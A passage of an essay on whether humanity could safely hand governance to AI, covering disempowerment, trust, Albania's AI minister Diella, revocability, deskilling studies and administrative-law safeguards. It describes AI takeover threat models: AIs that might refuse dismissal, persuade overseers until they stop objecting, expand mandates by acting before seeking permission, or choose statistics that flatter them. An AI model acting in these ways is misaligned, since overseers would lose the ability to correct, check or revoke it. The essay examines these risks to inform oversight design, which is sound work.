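Kulveit and colleagues think this would only move the problem. People who lived on such payments would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Citizens might keep the vote, but politicians who left the drafting and interpretation of laws to AIs would have less and less control over what happened after an election. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) similarly predicts that people will keep their voting rights and formal authority after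 they have lost actual power.

The evidence from existing states is mixed. Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and is still among the most democratic countries. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still taxes its people heavily and needs them to work. Cotton planters in the American South depended on enslaved people for almost everything and gave them no say, which is evidence that the need for people's work gives them bargaining power only if they are free to withhold it.

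Much of this argument is also about results, and for now we are assuming that the AI decides well. A good AI would not let people go hungry because it had no use for their work. But the loss of influence would still matter on the participation version of the wish. If a hundred thousand nurses refuse to work nights, hospitals have to change, whatever the health minister prefers. If nobody needed nurses, they could shape the health service only to the extent that somebody, perhaps a kind AI, chose to listen to them.

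### Trust, blame and domination

Human officials also have a relationship with the people who live with their decisions. Around 1980 the Federal Reserve, under its chairman Paul Volcker, raised interest rates to nearly 20 per cent to bring inflation down. Builders who could no longer sell houses posted him pieces of timber, and farmers drove their tractors to the Federal Reserve's headquarters. They held him personally responsible for what had happened to them and wanted him to know it.

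In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance. On her account, we trust someone when we accept that they could harm us through ill will or indifference, because we expect that they won't. We can rely on a clock or a stranger's habits, but only someone we trust can betray us. For example, Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had overslept, they might have been late, but he would not have betrayed them.

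By this standard, people can trust foreign central bankers, and probably digital copies too, since a copy can care about the public and feel ashamed of letting it down. The AIs may have an identical record, but unless they have something like good will, people can rely on them but not trust them. The defender would then object at the last step, the move to AIs. If she also wants officials to share the risks they impose, she would have doubts earlier, because a foreigner who works from abroad doesn't pay the country's food prices and a digital copy doesn't need food.

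It is debatable how much this matters for a central bank. Most people can't name the governor, let alone the 900 employees, and their attitude to the bank may already be closer to reliance than to trust. The relationship seems more important with a judge or a social worker, who makes decisions about individual people and has to face them.

The relationship with a human delegate can also be a bad one. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) argues that automated decisions can make people freer and more equal by reducing some people's power over others. It draws on Philip Pettit's theory of domination, in which one agent dominates another if he has uncontrolled power to interfere with her choices, even if he never uses it. A slave with a kind master isn't free, because everything depends on the master staying kind. Laws reduce domination by limiting what officials may do, but officials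 still have to interpret the laws. If the police may search anyone they reasonably suspect, a person on the street depends partly on one officer's judgement of what is reasonable.

An automated system that applied a fixed rule would have no will of its own, so nobody would have to flatter it or worry about its mood. Citizens would know in advance how it would treat them. Sparks and Jayaram compare this with living under laws made by people long dead, who can't be anyone's social superiors. They acknowledge that whoever sets up a system can build their own interests into it, as a bank might with a program that decides on loans. They therefore want elected representatives to be the ones who adopt such systems, citizens to be able to contest the results, and the systems to consider only factors that everyone can accept.

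Central banking offers a good example of a fixed rule. In 1993 the American economist John Taylor proposed a formula that matched the Federal Reserve's recent decisions quite closely. If *π* is inflation and *y* is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its sustainable level, the interest rate should be

*i* = 2 + *π* + 0.5(*π* − 2) + 0.5*y*.

With inflation at 4 per cent and output 1 per cent below the sustainable level, the formula gives a rate of 2 + 4 + 1 − 0.5 = 6.5 per cent. If parliament required the bank to follow the formula, anyone who accepted the figures for inflation and output could check the rate, and lobbying the committee would be pointless. Builders might still suffer, but they would no longer depend on the opinions of nine people.

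The AIs in our thought experiment, however, match the record of a committee that used its judgement, so they would have to use judgement too, for instance about whether a rise in oil prices will last. An AI that chose humanity's laws and aims would have much more discretion than any central banker. Sparks and Jayaram's argument depends on replacing discretion with rules, and they set aside highly advanced AI that has something like a will. So they give the critic a good reason to let an AI apply rules that people have made, but not to let it make the rules.

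Sparks and Jayaram have doubts even about automating the application of rules. They expect anyone who imagines a machine sending her to prison to feel uneasy, even if the sentence is perfectly just, and they consider several explanations. One is that a human judge could in theory end up in the dock, but judges rarely do. Other writers suggest it is enough if the judge and the defendant could have had each other's lives. Sparks and Jayaram reply that if a society chose its lifelong rulers by lottery when they were children, anyone might have become a ruler, but the society would not be a democracy.

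Sparks and Jayaram suggest that people can judge the officials who judge them. They can blame and resent officials, who will feel it. This gives people some influence over how officials use their discretion, and makes officials vulnerable in return. People can complain about a computer program, but resenting it makes no more sense than resenting a formula. They could blame whoever designed it, but the further the designer is from the decision, the more easily he can say that he didn't foresee it. Sparks and Jayaram aren't sure that democracy requires blame. Criticism may be enough, since society isn't a close personal relationship like a marriage.

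Together, these arguments imply that an AI could dominate people only if it had a will, and that only then might people be able to blame it, or even trust it in Baier's sense. So a defender who objects to the AI central bankers because they are only machines can't also object that they would be masters. Nor can the critic say both that rule by AI is as impersonal as a formula and that the AI is wise enough to choose humanity's aims, unless such wisdom is possible without anything like a will.

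### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reports that he said Diella would manage and award all public tenders, long a source of corruption scandals in Albania, and that the government gave no details of how humans would supervise it. Diella began as a chatbot that helped people obtain documents from the state's website. As a minister, it appeared on screens in parliament as a woman in traditional dress, with the face and voice of an actress who later sued the government.

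Rama's case for Diella resembled Sparks and Jayaram's case for automation. He called Albania a nation of cousins, where everybody knows somebody, and argued that technology has no friends and isn't afraid of reprisals. But he also said the government was delegating only the rapid processing of data to Diella, not final decisions, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*. Opposition members asked whom the police would arrest if the new minister made a mistake or helped somebody commit fraud.

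There is little sign that Diella has decided anything important. A year after the appointment, the head of Albania's procurement agency said the project was still in development and its staff had only just finished writing the technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Humans made the known decisions. Rama created the post, and the state's information agency built and ran the system with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

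Prosecutors have since charged the director of that agency. They allege that its officials took bribes to rig tenders for a criminal group, which won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. ABC Color found no indication that anyone had used Diella for this. Even so, the case shows why Sparks and Jayaram worry about who controls an automated system. Diella has no relatives to favor, but that offers little protection if the people who maintain its software might favor their own.

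Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the presidential decrees behind the appointment. Albania's Constitutional Court rejected their request on 8 October 2026, mostly on technical grounds. According to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026), the court found that the members lacked the legal standing to bring a dispute between branches of the state, and that it could not review decrees of this kind. But it also said that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers. Two judges dissented because they thought the provisions were unconstitutional, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

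The court published its full reasons on 9 November. It described Diella as a platform that has no legal personality and cannot act independently, and said that the decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet. Anyone who holds a public power by law remains responsible for anything they do with the help of AI, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026). The court also wanted human supervision and a way to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026).

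The ruling partly answers the opposition's question, since a human official is accountable for every contract. But suppose Diella one day ranks thousands of bids, and an official always approves the top-ranked one. Albanians could blame him, but he could truthfully say he had relied on a better judge than himself. He would be the author of the decision only in Hobbes's sense, because he would answer for it without having shaped it.

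## Whether a delegation can be taken back

Albania's Constitutional Court wanted officials to have a way to suspend Diella. They could do that easily today because humans still award the contracts. Suppose Diella had ranked every bid for thirty years and nobody had needed to learn how to compare them. The government would still have the right to switch it off, but new roads and hospitals would have to wait until officials had learned to compare bids themselves.

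A delegation is effectively revocable if people can notice that it is going wrong, end it and manage without it, so the legal right to end it is not enough. People need four things: a way to notice failure, an alternative to the delegate, someone who still has the skill to do the work, and a delegate that complies when dismissed. A woman who pays an accountant to do her taxes usually has all four. The tax office writes to her if the figures look wrong, other accountants know how to do the work and would like her business, and her own accountant has to return her papers if she asks. But lacking even one of the four can keep her stuck. If her accountant hides his mistakes well, for example, she won't know to switch to another.

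The argument so far has assumed that the AI would decide well. If so, the power to revoke the delegation in practice matters mainly to people who hold the final-say version of the wish, because they want to be able to change humanity's aims even when nothing has gone wrong. But if the AI might decide badly, everyone has reason to want that power, including people who care only about results.

### Power held in trust

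In the second of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke describes government as a trust. A people gives its legislature power for a purpose, much as a dying man might leave money with a friend for his children's schooling. If the legislators use the power for something else, it returns to the people, who can give it to others. Locke thinks the people should judge whether the legislators have broken the trust, since whoever appoints a deputy must be able to judge whether the deputy is doing his job. He expects people to put up with many mistakes and bad laws before they rebel.

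Locke also argues that nobody can give away more power than he has. Since nobody has a right to destroy his own life, nobody can give another person absolute power over it. A legislature can't pass on its power to make laws either, because it holds that power only on the people's behalf. On this view, a parliament could not hand lawmaking to an AI by passing an act, and the people would have to do it themselves.

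Locke's account doesn't fully support the wish for humanity to author its own future. He says that unless a people sets a time limit when it establishes a government, it can't take power back while the government keeps the trust. An AI that governed well could therefore stay in power forever, however much people wanted to govern themselves again. If a ruler breaks the trust but refuses to leave, Locke's remedy is armed resistance, which would be little use against an AI that controlled the army.

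In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill explains why the law refuses to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself as a slave. We usually let people make bargains that look foolish to us, because we respect their liberty and because their choice suggests that they want what they chose. But a man who sells himself gives up every later choice, which destroys the liberty that was the reason for letting him make the bargain. Mill therefore denies that freedom could require letting him be "free not to be free". By the same reasoning, a permanent handoff would be the last decision humanity made about its own future. It would also bind later generations, whereas Mill's slave binds only himself.

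Mill accepts some binding commitments. He grants that people constantly have to agree to limits on their freedom, and that those who have led others to rely on them may be obliged to continue. A ten-year handoff would be a limit of this kind, provided that people could really end it when the term was up.

Some commitments, though, are useful only if the people who make them can't back out. Forethought's podcast asked whether humanity should tie itself to the mast, an image from the *Odyssey*. Odysseus has his crew tie him up so that he can hear the Sirens without going to his death, and they untie him once the ship has passed. In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives an example with no planned end. The United States and China might let AIs enforce a promise to respect each other's sovereignty forever, because neither trusts the other's politicians to keep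 it. A promise that either country could withdraw next week would protect neither. The arrangement could still allow them to release each other by agreement, and it would bind them only on that question.

### How revocable everyday delegation is

A patient who loses confidence in her doctor can find another, but her country can't dismiss all its doctors, because nobody else could do their work. Some institutions are hard to change by design. An amendment to the US Constitution needs the approval of 38 of the 50 states, so the 13 smallest, with less than 5 per cent of the population, could block one. The European Central Bank's independence rests on a treaty that all 27 members of the European Union would have to agree to change. There is good reason for this, since a government that could sack central bankers at will might make them cut interest rates before every election. The forces that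 steer history, according to *the choice transition*, include things that humans chose but can't easily change. The critic can say that people already live with delegations they could hardly take back, and mostly approve of them.

People can take back some of what they have delegated to an institution, even if they could never abolish the institution itself. In 1949 António Egas Moniz won a Nobel Prize for inventing the lobotomy, an operation that cut connections in the brain to treat mental illness. Within about twenty years, doctors had largely abandoned it. Relatives and other doctors could see what it did to patients, new drugs offered an alternative, and no single organisation could require hospitals to continue it.

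Britain's departure from the EU was a larger reversal. Britain had left its trade negotiations to the European Commission for more than forty years, and after the 2016 referendum it had very few experienced negotiators. In 2017 it appointed Crawford Falconer, a former New Zealand ambassador to the World Trade Organization, as its chief trade negotiation adviser. Britain could hire people with the skills it had largely lost because another country had kept those skills.

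Revocability is therefore mostly a matter of degree. A patient may need a few weeks to change surgeons, Britain needed more than three years to leave the EU, and no country could give up modern medicine on terms its people would accept. The defender can't simply say that everyday delegation is revocable and a handoff isn't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that the danger becomes existential when people permanently lose the means to revise an arrangement, and adds that failing to recover by a particular date doesn't prove they have lost them. A handoff that took three centuries to reverse would still be reversible, but that would be of little help to the ten or so generations who lived under it.

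Even if handing decisions to AI differs from everyday delegation only in degree, a large enough difference can still support the wish for humanity to author its own future. When a patient changes surgeons or a country leaves a union, somebody outside the delegation still knows how to do the work. If humanity as a whole handed its main decisions to AI and let its own institutions decay, there would be no outside group of people with the skills to take over.

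### When the delegate is far more capable

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have broadly similar minds. To see what happens without that assumption, Rost imagines a superintelligence with a limited public role, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. A constitution confines it to that role, human institutions can suspend or dissolve it and must periodically renew its mandate, and it tries to do its job. This is much milder than an AI government. Rost applies six tests to it and finds four failures that he thinks would persist however people built the system.

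| Test | What it asks | Rost's result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess and accept the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and a solution would need new political theory |
| Accountability | Can anyone make it explain itself, and penalise it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and control its power over them? | Fails, and a solution would need new political theory |
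| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can society cope if it breaks down? | Fails, but better design might help |

On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial program that predicted reoffending, even though its developer kept its workings secret. The program was a simple statistical model, so people could have understood it if the developer had published it. But if a superintelligence's advantage comes from thoughts that no human can have, publishing those thoughts would not let people understand them.

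Domination poses a similar problem. When officials have too much uncontrolled power, a country can replace them or rewrite their mandate. Neither step would help much if the power came from a gap in ability between those who hold it and everyone else.

A limited mandate would also tend to grow. Legislatures that saw how well the AI handled treaties might vote to give it trade policy and then taxation, and each vote could be democratic. In an emergency, the AI might act first and get permission afterwards. Because most problems overlap, it could nearly always argue that doing its job properly required dealing with related problems too. Rost thinks independent reviewers could police the limits of the mandate, and that several AIs checking one another would be safer than a single system, because society would have nothing to fall back on if a single system failed.

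Existing institutions also do badly on some of these tests, but they rarely fail all of them at once. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but its governor has to testify to parliament, and the government can replace her when her term ends. Members of parliament can judge her testimony because they have their own economists and the inflation figures are public. Humans could accept a superintelligence's reasons, hold it to account and contest its decisions only if they could independently assess what it was doing. If they couldn't, Rost argues, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would fail together.

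An invented example shows how much independence between checks matters. Suppose a court, an auditor, a regulator, a parliamentary committee and the press all examine an AI's decisions, and each misses a serious error 10 per cent of the time. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss the same error is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five rely on the same capacity, such as understanding the AI's own account of what it did, they miss the same errors and the chance rises to 1 in 10. Even if only a tenth of each body's misses have a shared cause, that cause makes all five miss an error about 1 time in 100, a thousand times as often as if they were independent.

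Rost considers the objection that he took his tests from democratic theory, so a superintelligence was bound to fail them. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results, which they would not if he had rigged the tests. That won't persuade someone who thinks only outcomes matter. They can add that people often judge outcomes without following the reasoning behind them, as Aristotle's dinner guest does. Rost partly answers this by suggesting that AI should govern only where people can assess outcomes. People could check whether an AI had reduced infant mortality, but would find it much harder to check whether it had chosen the right aims for humanity. The AI might also know better than they did which statistics would make it look good.

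### The king and his vizier

Kokotajlo distinguishes between handing over trust and handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they let AIs reach a position where the AIs could, if they chose, do them great harm or even take over the world. They hand over decisions when AIs decide in practice, even if a human formally approves. Both also happen on a small scale. Someone who lets an AI write most of his software trusts it not to plant security holes that he would never find. If he also accepts nearly everything it suggests at the press of a key, he has handed over the decisions as well.

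Kokotajlo compares delegation to a child king letting a Grand Vizier run his kingdom. The king's word is still law, but anyone predicting whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes would study the vizier's mind and ignore the king's. In *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, a human committee supervises superintelligences in much the same way. Whenever its members object, the AI patiently explains why they are wrong and they come to agree, so eventually they stop objecting.

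The king can take his power back as long as the vizier obeys him. Unlike the committee, he will grow up, but for now he can't tell when he should take it back and couldn't govern if he did. Once someone has handed off trust, however, it is up to the AI whether to comply. Kokotajlo finds it hard to imagine AIs that make all the important decisions but couldn't take over, so a society that hands off its decisions will probably hand off trust too. He expects powerful people to hand off trust too early, while doing so is still dangerous, and to hand off decisions too late, keeping humans involved who mostly slow things down.

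An AI that would step down when told to might still bring about a future people didn't want. Kokotajlo compares such an AI to a charity's chief executive who never lies to the board and would leave if it dismissed her, but whose values differ from the board's. The board has the power to stop her, but it may not see where she is taking the charity until the charity has changed a good deal.

One reader objected that, on Kokotajlo's definition, people already hand off trust to one another. A company's employees could together destroy it, and if every worker in the country joined in, they could take everything the shareholders own. Yet it would be odd to say that shareholders have handed off trust to the working class. Kokotajlo liked the analogy and admitted that it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his proposal. The analogy also helps the critic, since shareholders are untroubled by depending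 on people who could refuse to comply.

But shareholders are safe largely because their employees would find it hard to act together. Employees want different things and need their wages, and somebody would probably warn the board. Thousands of copies of one AI model might not have that difficulty, just as identical copies of a central banker would all refuse an order or all obey it. The reader who raised the objection preferred to ask how much oversight there is, and whether one AI holds power or several competing AIs do. Those questions show the difference between employees and AIs more clearly than the word "trust" does.

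### Whether people lose the skill

A study of Polish doctors offers some of the most direct evidence on whether people lose a skill once AI helps them with it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues followed four centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to point out possible growths (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Doctors then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after.

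The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The researchers did not assign patients at random to the earlier or later period, so the two groups may have differed. More of the later patients were men, but doctors find adenomas more often in men, so this makes the decline harder to explain. Zhou points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas as before. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. *Augmentation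 or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss of skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that came closer to testing whether a delegation can be taken back. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 per cent while using it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change in either group between the first phase and the last. However, three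 of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

Both results may be right. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. The loss may therefore fade once doctors work without AI again.

That is reassuring for a handoff of a year or two. But the Norwegian doctors had all learned to perform colonoscopies before the trial, and they kept performing them throughout, with AI only pointing things out on the screen. Over longer periods, a society keeps a skill only if it trains new people. Suppose officials work for 40 years, the same number retire and are replaced each year, and an AI takes over all their decisions. Even if nobody forgets anything, after 20 years half the staff will never have made such a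 decision, and after 40 years none of them will have.

### Keeping a way back

Administrative law offers some possible remedies. In the United States, it governs agencies that may drift from their purpose and that know more about their subjects than the Congress that created them or the courts that review them. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws preliminary lessons from administrative law for using AI to help govern AI.

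Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be very explicit if it wants the agency to settle a major question. An agency that proposes a rule has to let the public comment on it. Even if courts can't judge whether an agency's decision was correct, they check whether it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than ones it made up afterwards. Caputo suggests similar rules for AI. For example, an AI might propose the level of risk at which a company has to test its models thoroughly, and a human official would accept or reject the proposal. He would consider having humans decide or closely supervise some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI.

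These rules would help people to notice failures and keep each delegation narrow. But a court that checks an agency's reasons must be able to tell a real reason from an excuse, and a very capable AI could write a flawless justification for whatever it had decided. Caputo hopes that researchers will learn to inspect an AI's internal workings, or to monitor the text in which it reasons step by step, which could let a court learn more about an AI than it can about a human official. Rost is more cautious, because current methods identify individual features inside a model but don't explain its decisions.

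Legal limits also need someone willing to enforce them. Locke's view that a legislature can't give away its power to make laws survives in American constitutional law, but the Supreme Court has hardly ever struck down a law on that ground since it did so in 1935. A constitution could instead make an AI's mandate expire unless people renewed it, so they could end it without having to prove that the AI had failed. But a parliament that couldn't keep the electricity on without the AI would renew the mandate every time.

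AIs might also return power voluntarily. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests several reasons. They could conclude that humans had handed over power without enough agreement, or that the emergency that led to the handoff had passed. They could find that they needed to become more capable to achieve their goals, but couldn't ensure they would stay trustworthy if they did. An AI might even discover that its values were faulty and be honest enough to step down. If power returned only when the AI chose, people might regain the final say, but they would not have had it in the meantime.

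Human rulers have occasionally done something similar. Rost mentions Cincinnatus, who became dictator of Rome in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. He held power so briefly that the Senate still knew how to govern. The essay on handoff recommends keeping human decision-making institutions in place so that they could take over again.

A reader replied that institutions can formally survive while their members lose the ability to run anything. A parliament that reviews an AI's proposals practises judging them, but not devising plans or carrying them out under pressure. People learn to judge difficult work largely by doing it, so the members' judgement would decline too, though their reviews might still sound competent long after that. Keeping humans in practice would also seem more wasteful the better the AI governed.

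Some organisations maintain skills they rarely need. In 2015 the US Naval Academy went back to teaching officers to navigate by the stars, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. A government could similarly leave some decisions to humans so that officials stay able to make them. Suppose an AI gets 1 per cent of planning applications wrong and human officials get 4 per cent wrong. If humans decide one application in twenty, there will be 115 errors in every 10,000 decisions instead of 100. The applicants affected may object, but keeping the skill seems worth the 15 extra errors.

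Staying in practice is much harder for the decisions that matter most to humanity's authorship of its own future. A country can't adopt a new constitution every few years just for practice, and an exercise teaches people less than a real decision because nobody has to live with the result. The surest way for humanity to remain able to choose its main aims would be to keep choosing them, and to leave to AI the decisions that people could safely forget how to make.
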